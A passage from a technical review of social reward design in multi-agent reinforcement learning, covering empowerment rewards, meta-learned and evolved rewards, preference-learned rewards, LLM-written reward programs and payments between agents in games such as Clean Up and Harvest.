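These results come from one game and three random seeds, with no test with new partners. The two terms that account for benefit require the other agent's rewards or its predictions of future reward. This makes the method harder to use among agents from different designers, the setting where influence seemed most useful.

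### Rewarding partners that respond

van der Heiden and colleagues address the cost of unpredictability instead. Their reward, transfer empowerment, measures how much one agent could influence another, whether or not it does:

$$E_{i \to j}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I\big(A_j^{t+1};\, A_i^t \mid s\big).$$

$I$ is the mutual information between agent $i$'s action and agent $j$'s next action in state $s$. The calculation uses the policy $\omega$ that would give agent $i$ the most influence, but agent $i$ doesn't have to follow it. In the example with A and B, transfer empowerment stays at 0.69 even if A always goes right, because B would still follow if A went left.

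Training also adjusts each agent's policy to respond more reliably to others, so that agents don't rely on fixed habits that their training partners happen to share.

In the simplest of the three speaker–listener tasks, transfer empowerment made the agents perform worse, raising their average final distance from 0.22 to 0.41. It made little difference in the task with more landmarks than symbols for naming them. In the hardest task, where the listener had to avoid obstacles and couldn't see the landmarks, transfer empowerment reduced the average distance from 0.52 to 0.44 and more than halved the collision rate. The listener had learned to treat one of the speaker's symbols as an instruction to stop, while listeners trained without transfer empowerment never used the waiting action.

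The agents in all these tasks shared a single team reward, so the experiments don't test whether transfer empowerment helps in a social dilemma. Van der Heiden and colleagues also leave tests with unfamiliar partners to future work, although they designed the method to help agents cope with changes in a partner's behaviour.

The reward is the same whether a response is good or bad. If B runs away whenever A approaches, transfer empowerment is high because B responds reliably. Responsiveness can also make an agent easier to exploit. In Clean Up, if an agent goes to clean the river whenever its partner stops cleaning, the partner can spend the whole episode eating.

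### Rewarding the options others keep

A designer can also reward an agent for what others are able to do, whether or not they respond to the agent. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) proposes training an agent to maximise another agent's choices without knowing its goal. The argument is that more options are useful for a large share of possible goals, so an agent that increases another's options will often help it.

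A simple measure of choice is the logarithm of the number of places another agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Suppose B can reach four places, and A can open a path either to one more, which has berries, or to three more, which have apples. Opening the path to the berries raises the measure to $\ln 5$ (about 1.61), while opening the one to the apples raises it to $\ln 7$ (about 1.95). A opens the path to the apples even if B wants only berries. A might also block B from a narrow dead end, because B would have fewer options there, even if the dead end contains the only berries on the map.

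A's reward also depends on how many steps ahead the measure covers. If B is ten steps from a closed door and the measure covers only five, A gets no reward for opening it. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* reports altruistic behaviour in its experiments, but also failures that depend on the method's settings. The paper offers no strict guarantee that maximising another agent's choices will increase that agent's reward.

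Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use a measure based on control. An agent's empowerment is the greatest mutual information it could create between its own actions and the future state it observes. Other agents' actions count as noise, because they make that future harder to control. With a single action and a single observed quantity, their approximation reduces to

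$$E_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{S_i}{\sigma^2 + I_i}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the variation that agent $i$ could cause in what it observes, $I_i$ is the variation that other agents cause, and $\sigma^2$ is sensor noise. If $S_i$ is 15 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, empowerment is about 1.39 with no interference and 0.69 when $I_i$ is 4. An egoistic agent acts to increase its own empowerment, while an altruistic one acts to increase the empowerment of an agent that the designer chooses.

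Shah and colleagues first tested this on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with its own motor. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent often swung upright and held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top. Making one agent altruistic allowed its partner to get upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak.

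They also simulated flocks in which each agent controlled its heading. In a flock of 100, they made one agent egoistic and had all the others maximise its empowerment. The others lined up with one another while the egoistic agent moved against them. Its empowerment rose, but the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

The same objective therefore produced organised behaviour in two very different systems. But neither system had task rewards, so the results don't show whether the chosen agents were better off. If the weaker pendulum's task had been to hang still, its altruistic partner could have made it fail by lifting it. The method also needs a model of how the system moves to calculate actions, and a designer may not have one for a new task.

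The designer also has to decide what each agent's empowerment should cover. Shah and colleagues used the pendulum's angle and the flock member's heading. In Clean Up, an agent gets no reward for cleaning the river if the measure covers only where other agents can go, because growing apples doesn't open up new parts of the map. Cleaning can be rewarded if the measure covers how many apples the others could eat, but then the designer has assumed that they want apples.

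## Reward functions learned across many training runs or from judgements of outcomes

A designer who uses an influence or empowerment reward still has to choose what the agent should influence or control. A search program can make some of these choices. The designer specifies how to score the outcome of training, and the program searches for a reward function that leads to a good score. The score might be the task reward that agents earn while they learn, or a judgement of which of two episodes went better for the group.

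### The optimal reward problem

The best reward to learn from is not always the task reward. Researchers call the search for it the optimal reward problem. As Zheng and colleagues set it up, each agent starts with random policy parameters $\theta_0$ and faces a task $\mathcal{T}$ drawn from some distribution. It then trains for a fixed number of episodes, called its lifetime, on a reward function with parameters $\eta$. The aim is to find the $\eta$ that maximises

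$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and the sum runs over the whole lifetime. The agent itself maximises only the learned reward, while the search uses task reward to judge how good the learned reward is.

In Zheng and colleagues' room with three objects, object A is assigned a value between −1 and 1 for each lifetime, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode, and one that always goes to A averages zero. An agent that tries A and C once each, then sticks with the better one, averages about 0.40 in every later episode. Over a lifetime of 50 episodes, it collects about 19 before discounting, compared with 12.5 for the agent that always goes to C.

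The agent can't carry what it has found from one episode to the next, but the learned reward function takes the agent's whole lifetime history as input. The function learned to reward going to A or C first, then the other, then whichever was better. In another room, the agent had to pick up a key, which was worth nothing, before it could open a box. Agents trained on task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. Picking up the key resembles cleaning the river because both are unrewarded work that makes a later reward possible, although the agent that picks up the key keeps the whole benefit.

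### Following a reward's effect through learning

Earlier researchers looked for good rewards by trying many candidates. Zheng and colleagues used gradients instead. An agent updates its policy to earn more learned reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta),$$

where $J_\eta$ is the expected return under the learned reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A small change in $\eta$ changes the updated policy $\theta'$, which changes what the agent does next and how much task reward it earns. The chain rule combines these effects into what researchers call a meta-gradient:

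$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)\;\nabla_\eta \theta'\,\big].$$

The last factor is the effect of the reward function on the policy. The other two show which changes to the policy would increase the lifetime's task reward. Suppose that adding 0.1 to the learned reward for reaching C would make the next policy choose C 2 percentage points more often, and that each percentage point adds 0.3 to lifetime return. The change would then add 0.6, so the search should increase the reward for C. Agents that learn what rewards to give one another can use a similar calculation.

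A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to backpropagate through. Zheng and colleagues backpropagated through five at a time and trained a second network to predict the task reward for the rest of the lifetime. They updated the reward function 200,000 times, averaging each update over 64 lifetimes.

In the tests described earlier, the learned reward still helped new agents that had different controls or used Q-learning. Copied policies did badly when the controls were reversed because they were strongly biased towards the original controls.

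These are good demonstrations of learner transfer, but each involved a single agent in a small grid world. Another of their experiments suggests how a learned reward might fail elsewhere. The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, and the learned reward started penalising the agent's current choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour more random, so it adapted quickly. If the swaps came at other times, these penalties would needlessly disrupt good behaviour. A social reward learned alongside one population could similarly depend on when its members usually change their behaviour.

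Meta-gradients also require the search program to differentiate through the agent's learning algorithm. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) avoid this by treating the reward function as a second reinforcement learner. Its actions are the rewards it gives, and it learns from how well the agent does at the task. This works with any learning algorithm, though the training signal may be noisier. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, training each agent for only 4,000 steps. When the start and goal positions varied, agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed hand-designed reward, though each agent again learned alone.

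### Evolving a reward for a group

Applying the same search to a social dilemma would mean training a whole group from scratch many times. A lifetime in the three-object room lasts at most 500 steps, but groups in Clean Up often need many millions. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed by evolving the reward while the agents kept learning.

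They used Clean Up and Harvest with five players. Each agent's reward was its task reward plus the output of a small neural network:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big).$$

The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains a fading running total of each player's rewards, with agent $i$'s own total first. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network has only two hidden units. With suitable weights, the network can penalise an agent for being ahead or behind, much like inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues found their weights by trying many combinations, while Wang and colleagues evolved theirs.

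The 50 policies in the population learned by reinforcement learning within and across episodes. On a slower timescale, the program replaced the less successful networks with copies of the more successful ones and made small random changes to the reward weights.

This fails if each agent has its own reward network and the program scores that network by the agent's own task reward. In the earlier example of four agents at a river, cleaning lowers an agent's own return by 1 but raises the group's total by 5. Selection therefore removes any reward network that leads its agent to clean the river, even though the group would earn more if agents cleaned.

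Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was assortative matching, which groups cooperative agents together. At the river, a group of four cleaners would get 5 each and a group of four free-riders would get nothing, so selection would favour cleaning. The other was to give all the players in an episode the same reward network and judge that network by the group's total return. A network that made everyone clean would score 20, and one that made nobody clean would score 0. The policies still competed on their individual returns.

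Without reward networks, groups earned about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest. When the program matched agents at random, giving each agent its own network didn't help in Clean Up and helped only moderately in Harvest. Assortative matching alone didn't help, but combining it with individual networks worked very well. Shared networks with random matching did about as well, and both methods roughly equalled the results of the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand.

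Assortative matching needs a reliable measure of cooperation. In Clean Up, Wang and colleagues counted how often an agent had chosen to clean in its last episode. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the others, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also count as cooperative. Shared networks avoid this problem, but the designer must give every player the same reward, which isn't possible when different companies train the agents.

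Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the running totals with each agent's prediction of its future reward. This generally made the results worse and less stable, probably because the predictions are poor early in training. Mohamed and colleagues' look-ahead, which also relied on predicted returns, helped in some conditions and caused failures in others.

### Frozen rewards and new populations

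The evolved networks differed between the two games. In Clean Up, one of the two output weights in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up near zero. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need different social preferences in the two games. Finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough in Clean Up, but agents in Harvest may have needed something more complex to prevent overharvesting.

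The weights are only indirect evidence about transfer. Different weights can produce the same reward; for example, doubling $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and halving $\mathbf{v}$ leaves it unchanged. Two very different rewards could also both work in the same game. A direct test would freeze the network that evolved in Clean Up and use it to train a new population in Harvest. Wang and colleagues report no such test, and none appears to have been published for any other evolved social reward.

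Wang and colleagues also do not report training new agents on a finished reward network in the game where it evolved. When the program replaced a policy, the new one started with the weights of a more successful one, so by the end of evolution the reward networks were training experienced agents. The optimal reward problem requires a reward that teaches beginners well, and a network could be poor at that but good at keeping experienced agents cooperative. Wang and colleagues paired each network with many different policies, which makes it less likely to depend on a particular group, but all those policies had learned in the same population.

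Using a frozen network in a new game would also raise practical problems. The network takes exactly five running totals as input, so it can't be used with seven players without modification. It may also depend on how common apples are. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the totals faded by 2.5% per step, so an agent that ate an apple every ten steps would have a total of about 4. Suppose a hidden unit responds only to totals above 3. If apples were half as common, the total would be about 2 and the unit would stay off. A formula like inequity aversion has a similar problem with scale, but a designer can see which number to change.

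### Learning a reward from which episode went better

Sometimes a designer can recognise a good outcome for a group without knowing which actions to reward. The designer can then learn a reward from judgements about which episodes went better. This does not require anyone to produce good group behaviour first, as inferring a reward from demonstrations does.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, applied this idea to groups of five agents in Harvest. They call the method Multi-Agent Reward Prediction. After each episode, a program scores the whole group on a social metric, such as how many apples it ate or how equally it shared them. A reward model $\hat r(o,a)$ then learns to predict which of two episodes scored higher. It takes one agent's observation and action and outputs a number. If $s_x$ is the sum of these numbers over record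 $x$, the model's predicted probability that $x$ is better than $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}.$$

For example, sums of 12 and 11 give the first record a 73% chance of being better. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ a lot. The agents share the reward model, but each trains its own policy on the reward predicted for its own actions. They don't receive the task reward or the metric. The program updates the reward model every 1,000 steps, using up to 5,000 stored episodes.

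In the joint version, a record contains what all five agents saw and did. In the local version, it contains only one agent's experience, but the label still comes from the whole episode. If one agent strips the field while four hold back, all five records can be labelled as worse. The model then needs many other episodes to learn that holding back wasn't the problem. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are coarse and may be noisy. They expect less confusion in their experiment because the agents tend to learn similar policies.

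Agents trained on task reward with PPO ate the apples too quickly and never recovered. Groups trained with either version avoided this and cooperated stably, and neither version was consistently better over five runs. The failure under task reward was partly due to PPO, since agents trained on the same reward with deep Q-learning learned some restraint. However, this took many more steps, and Caftory and colleagues report only one such run. They also didn't compare their method with other social rewards, so it is unclear whether it works better than inequity aversion or reward sharing.

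In the joint version, the model learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by four others. Both the surroundings and the stage of training had significant effects ($F > 15$, $p < 0.001$). In the local version, only the stage of training did, although that check counted apples anywhere in view instead of only the adjacent ones. Still, agents in the local version may have learned restraint for a reason other than a lower reward for eating scarce apples.

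### Agreeing with the judge is not enough

In the joint version, a reward model could agree with every judgement and still leave the agents in a social dilemma, because the comparisons don't require it to discourage eating isolated apples. When the metric is the total harvest, a reward of 1 per apple would rank every pair of episodes correctly, because its sum over all five agents is the total harvest. But this is the task reward, and agents trained on it with PPO stripped the field.

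This happens because the model learns from the group's sum, while each agent maximises only its own part. Many rewards fit the judgements, and the result depends on which one the model learns. Caftory and colleagues found one that encouraged restraint, but they don't claim that the method recovers a correct or unique way to divide the group's score into rewards for single steps.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for a method that learns a separate reward for each agent from comparisons. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward converges to the judge's criteria, apart from its scale and zero point. With $N$ comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

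Small errors in the learned reward can still add up over a long task. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 per step can change an agent's return by up to 1. Even if no agent could gain by changing its policy under the learned reward, an agent might still gain up to 2 by doing so under the judge's true criteria.

The guarantee also assumes that the comparisons cover all the states and actions relevant to each agent. This is hard to satisfy in a social dilemma, because agents that always strip the field produce no examples of patient harvesting for the judge to compare. Caftory and colleagues suggest that their store of old episodes may help, since it can include episodes from before the apples ran out. If the judge compares outcomes only by how many apples each agent eats, learning its criteria perfectly would reproduce the selfish reward.

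### Good scores for bad outcomes

The choice of metric can cause problems even if the reward model and the agents learn exactly what the designer asked for. Caftory and colleagues measure equality as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward and $N$ is the number of agents. If five agents eat one apple each, $E$ is 1. If four eat 100 each and the fifth eats 90, $E$ is about 0.98. A judge that looked only at equality would prefer the first episode, in which everyone nearly starves. A reward model trained on that judgement could learn to discourage eating.

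The sustainability metric is the average time at which agents receive a reward. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady eating scores about 500, but an agent that eats a single apple on the last step scores about 1,000. The peace metric is the share of time that agents are not knocked out by a beam. Agents that eat all the apples and then stand in an empty field can still get a perfect peace score.

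Real groups can also score well on these metrics while doing badly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used similar metrics to evaluate groups of ten agents. In Clean Up, agents that walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned had an equality score of 0.61 but earned only 0.10 per step. Groups using the best policies had an average equality score of only 0.54 but earned 2.75 per step. In Gathering, another apple-collecting game, a simple Q-learner had the highest sustainability score but earned only about a sixth as much as the best group.

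A metric that works in one game can also fail in another. In Caftory and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents can't lose reward, so the equality score stays between 0 and 1. In Gallego's version of Clean Up, cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1, so some agents can end up with negative totals. The lowest equality score in that experiment was −15.9. If the whole group's total is negative, the score can exceed 1, the value for perfect equality. For example, if four agents get nothing and the fifth loses 10, the group scores 1.8.

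Combining metrics can rule out some of these outcomes. Caftory and colleagues multiplied the group's harvest by its equality score. The group whose five agents each eat one apple then scores 5, while the group that eats 490 scores about 482. In their experiment, training on the product kept equality high without reducing the harvest, although the groups first went through a worse period of overharvesting. But the product still makes a debatable trade-off. If one of five agents eats 1,000 apples and the rest eat nothing, equality is 0.2 and the product is 200, the same as when everyone eats 40.

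Gallego used the social metrics as feedback rather than as a target. A language model wrote the agents' policies as code and revised them three times based on how they performed. It was always instructed to maximise average reward per agent, but in some runs its feedback also included the social metrics. In Clean Up, including them raised the reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gallego's explanation is that too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward, and the metrics help distinguish them. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, and too much lowers equality.

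Each condition had only three runs, and the ranges of results overlapped. Gallego also found that exploiting flaws in the simulation could raise both the reward and the social metrics, so adding more metrics doesn't necessarily expose such exploits.

Caftory and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept in a single environment. The same training procedure carried over to different metrics, but they trained a new reward model for each one and have not shown that a learned reward carries over to another game. Their judge was also a program that always applied the same formula, while people can be inconsistent or disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

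### Reward programs written by language models

A reward can also be a short computer program, which a designer can read more easily than a neural network's weights. Urgun and Gungor, for example, had a language model write reward programs for Overcooked. They were concerned about what they call incentive drift, in which a generated reward encourages agents to compete for bonuses instead of helping the team.

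The search ran separately in each of four kitchens, over two generations of four programs each. Before training, an automatic check confirmed that each program accepted the right inputs, always gave the same output for the same input, and kept its bonuses within limits. If a program crashed, the language model could try to repair it. After agents were trained on the first generation, the language model received feedback for the next one, including how evenly the programs divided the bonuses and how closely the agents' actions were linked.

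The check before training offers little protection against incentive drift, because even small bonuses can add up. An agent that receives a bonus of 0.1 per step would collect 20 over a 200-step episode, as much as the team gets for delivering a soup. Most of the protection comes from judging the trained agents by task reward.

The table shows the task reward per episode for agents trained without any bonuses and with the best program from each generation.

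| Kitchen | No bonuses | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest proportional gains came in the two kitchens where agents had to pass ingredients or avoid blocking each other. In Coordination Ring, Urgun and Gungor report a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries, but their averages of 0.15 before and 7.65 after would be a 51-fold increase. The 0.15 looks like an error. Each delivery is worth 20, so the reward of 13 before the increase implies 0.65 deliveries, which would make the increase nearly 12-fold.

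The search can find useful rewards for a particular kitchen, though the gains may be somewhat inflated. Each generation's figure comes from the best of up to four programs, and the reported spread covers variation between test episodes, not between repeated training runs. Urgun and Gungor did not test a program from one kitchen in another.

Overcooked is also not a social dilemma, because both agents receive the same task reward, so it is straightforward to choose programs by the team's reward. In Clean Up, the designer would have to choose a metric, such as total harvest or equality, and the search could then exploit that metric's weaknesses.

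In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designers will describe goals in ordinary language and leave the reward functions to language models. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system that used GPT-4 to write reward programs for simulated robots and did better than human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. But most of their evidence comes from single agents, and they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited.

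Su and colleagues expect their approach to transfer between tasks, but they have not tested this. They propose giving a language model the same instruction, to maximise coverage and minimise redundancy, for warehouse robots, security patrols, sensor networks and traffic. The model would also receive the code for each setting and write a new reward program for it. They would count transfer as successful if the agents reached more than 80% of the performance achieved with a reward designed for that setting.

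If it did work, only the instruction would transfer, not the reward program. This could still count as task transfer if the language model wrote each program before any agents had trained in the new setting. If it revised the program after seeing how they performed, it would be retuning the reward, as designers do with social preferences. Su and colleagues also point out that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" is ambiguous. It could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or helping, and in Clean Up each would need a different reward.

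## Rewards that agents pay to one another

In the methods described so far, a designer or a search program sets every agent's reward. Agents can also set part of one another's reward. An agent that wants apples could reward another for cleaning the river, and neither would need a built-in concern for fairness. But a reward changes behaviour only if the recipient learns from it, so a rule for giving rewards that works with one recipient may fail with another.

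The simplest version is gifting, introduced by Lupu and Precup in 2020, which gives each agent an extra action that sends a reward to another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that agents struggle to learn when to use it because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, credits an action only with what follows in the same episode.

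### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. Recipient $j$ trains on its task reward plus everything it is paid:

$$r_j + \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}.$$

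Once the recipients have updated their policies, the group plays another episode. Agent $i$ then adjusts its incentive function to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_i^{\,t}\Big] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}^{\,t},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is its task reward in the new episode, $p_{ij}$ are its payments in the old one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the cost of paying. The adjustment uses a meta-gradient taken through the recipients' policy updates.

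In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. An agent always gets 1 more by defecting, so a recipient becomes more likely to cooperate when it is paid at least 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Its cooperation is worth 2 to the payer, whatever the payer does, so even a selfish agent benefits from paying. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

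The cost of paying affects only the incentive function. It doesn't reduce the payer's task reward, and the payer's policy doesn't train on it. LIO therefore creates reward for the recipient instead of transferring it from the payer. The cost is the payment multiplied by $\alpha$, which was 0.0001 in Clean Up, so a payment of 2 cost 0.0002. Yang and colleagues found the results sensitive to $\alpha$. If it is too large, payments fall to zero before either agent has learned what payments can achieve. If it is zero, agents may make useless payments.

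### Results in Escape Room and Clean Up

In Escape Room with two agents and one needed at the lever, the highest possible total reward is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs, which was a strong result in 2020. Agents with a gifting action sometimes solved the game but often failed.

Yang and colleagues tested two LIO agents on small Clean Up maps. One specialised in cleaning, while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents and nearly as much as a centralised learner trained on the total reward.

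However, the agent receiving the rewards didn't always come out ahead. In one version of Escape Room, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The LIO agent at the door got close to the maximum reward, but the agent at the lever averaged less than zero, even counting the rewards it received from the other agent. Once it had learned to pull the lever, it explored less and less, so it kept pulling even when those rewards no longer covered its loss of 1.

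### When the recipient is new

LIO makes several assumptions about recipients:

- They learn by policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that led to high reward.
- The payer knows their policies and updates, or can estimate them from their observations, actions and rewards.
- They explore enough to try the actions that earn payments.
- They value a payment as much as the same amount of task reward, and cannot refuse it.

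Yang and colleagues tested a version in which each payer estimated the others' policies. It solved Escape Room more slowly, but the recipients were still policy-gradient learners. The payer's predictions could be wrong for other kinds of learners. Zhou, Hong and Kao argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) that modeling a partner's updates is implausible when the partner uses modern methods such as adaptive learning rates and replay of old experience.

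Some research on payments makes weaker assumptions about how recipients learn. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers learners that, over time, do about as well on average as if they had stuck to the best single strategy, which is true of many learning rules. But the payments come from a central body that also gives advice, not from another player. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), most work of this kind also assumes that the payer knows what the recipients want. That paper studies how a payer could learn this from their responses to payments.

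If a recipient doesn't learn, payments can't change what it does. A payer that tracks the recipient's real updates would find no benefit and reduce its payments to keep more of its own reward. A payer that relies on a model of the recipient's learning could keep paying, because the model predicts improvements that don't happen.

A trained recipient may also meet partners that don't pay. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proposes using gifts during training to make hunting less risky for a partner in the Stag Hunt, but warns that gifts can create new equilibria in which an agent's policy depends on receiving them. A cleaner with such a policy would stop cleaning with partners that don't pay, while one with a fixed habit, like the agent at the lever, would keep cleaning and could be exploited.

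A recipient that learns to exploit payments is harder to deal with. Yang and colleagues tested an apple-eater's learned incentive function on scripted partners. At several points in training, the function paid much more for cleaning waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it also paid for misses, probably because the apple-eater's real partner no longer missed and the apple-eater had forgotten the difference. A new partner could collect those payments without cleaning anything. LIO agents also sometimes stop paying partners that already cooperate reliably, so a recipient that planned ahead could gain by pulling the lever only when paid.

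### How a payer can profit from deception

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in Harvest where one agent rewards the others for exploring too little and keeps most of the apples. A simple calculation shows how this could work.

Suppose four skilled agents can each harvest 10 apples per episode without depleting the field, for a total of 40. One of them pays each of the others a reward of 11 to stay at the edge of the map. They accept, since 11 is more than 10, and the payer eats all 40 apples. If payments cost the payer almost nothing, as in LIO, the scheme is very profitable. The collective return is still 40, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The other three agents' training rewards have gone up, but a designer who wanted them to gather apples gets none from them.

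If payments come out of the payer's own reward, paying the others is no longer profitable in this case. The payer would pay out 33 and keep 7, less than the 10 it could earn by sharing the field. But if the others are still learning and collect only 2 apples each, the payer can offer them 3 each, pay out 9 in total and keep 31. The others then stop practising, so they never discover that they could have earned 10 each.

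The source of the gifted reward therefore matters. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two common rules: the giver either loses as much as it gives or draws on a separate gift budget for each episode. With a budget of 33, agents could make the gifts in the scheme above without losing any of their own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents give away part of their own reward. Chelărescu reports that Lupu and Precup had the most success in Harvest when gifts came out of the giver's reward, though their method needed a very large number of opportunities for altruism.

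An agent can also manipulate others by sending them the same positive payment whatever they do, as *PIMbot* (2023) describes. This works because recipients don't check the payments they get. The same agent could ignore payments from others and pursue only its own task reward. Chelărescu, and Yang and colleagues, suggest letting agents refuse payments based on what they know about the giver, but neither tests this.

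Payments that benefit both parties can still harm someone else. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) studied people who can have their learning agents pay one another. In a broad class of games, these payments made every player better off. In auctions, they led the bidders to collude, leaving the seller with little or no revenue.

### Returning favours without a payment channel

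An agent can also reward or punish a partner through ordinary moves in the game. Zhou and colleagues built agents called Reciprocators, which receive a social reward for doing so. They estimate how much each action raised or lowered the other agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent would usually do. Write $v_{ji}$ for the effect of partner $j$'s action on Reciprocator $i$, and $v_{ij}$ for the effect in the other direction. The Reciprocator keeps a balance and gets a reward based on it:

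$$B^t = B^{t-1} + v_{ji}^t - v_{ij}^t, \qquad F_i^t = B^{t-1}\, v_{ij}^t .$$

Suppose a partner's action raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, so the balance is 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's return by 1, it gets a reward of 2 × 1 = 2 and the balance falls to 1. If it had lowered the partner's return by 1 instead, its reward would have been −2. After harmful actions by the partner, the balance is negative, so the Reciprocator gets a reward for retaliating. The partner should learn that helping leads to better treatment, whatever learning rule it uses.

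Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each, which means they defected almost constantly. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator, they averaged −1.06 and −1.03, close to full cooperation. Zhou and colleagues also tested MFOS, a method that learns to steer other learners by practising over many complete training runs. MFOS exploited selfish learners, averaging −0.65 while they averaged −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, it averaged −0.98 and the Reciprocator averaged −1.06.

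The Reciprocators also did well in Coins, a grid game. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, that agent loses 2. Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator left more of its partner's coins alone than one paired with MFOS.

These results are encouraging because one social reward worked with several kinds of learner. But the agents were learning together, so the experiments didn't test partner transfer. The Reciprocators also needed to observe the whole game, including everyone's rewards, and Zhou and colleagues chose the weight of the social reward by hand.

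In some runs with a selfish learner, cooperation also rose and fell repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues explain that as the selfish learner became predictable, its measured effect on the Reciprocator shrank towards zero. The social reward faded, and the Reciprocator defected until its partner retaliated.

The formula may also be exploitable. If the balance is 2 and the Reciprocator helps its partner by 4, it gets a reward of 8 and the balance becomes −2. Harming the partner by 4 then gives another 8 and restores the balance to 2. An agent could in principle repeat this forever, like the agents passing an apple back and forth. The estimates offer some protection, because they would gradually adapt to a regular alternation until it counted as usual behaviour and had no measured effect.

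### Payments that adjust to changing rewards

A fixed payment can become too small when the task's rewards grow. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, needs a token worth at least 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If all the payoffs are multiplied by 10, the token must be worth at least 10. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that calculates payments from differences in reward.

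An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward $u_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour $j$ replies with $\Delta_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i$, where $\bar u_j$ is its own average reward in the current stretch of training. The agent then trains on

$$u_i' = u_i - \min_j \Delta_{ji} + \min_j \Delta_{ij},$$

where a term is zero if no exchange took place. Taking the minimum means that the neighbour doing worst sets the size of the adjustment.

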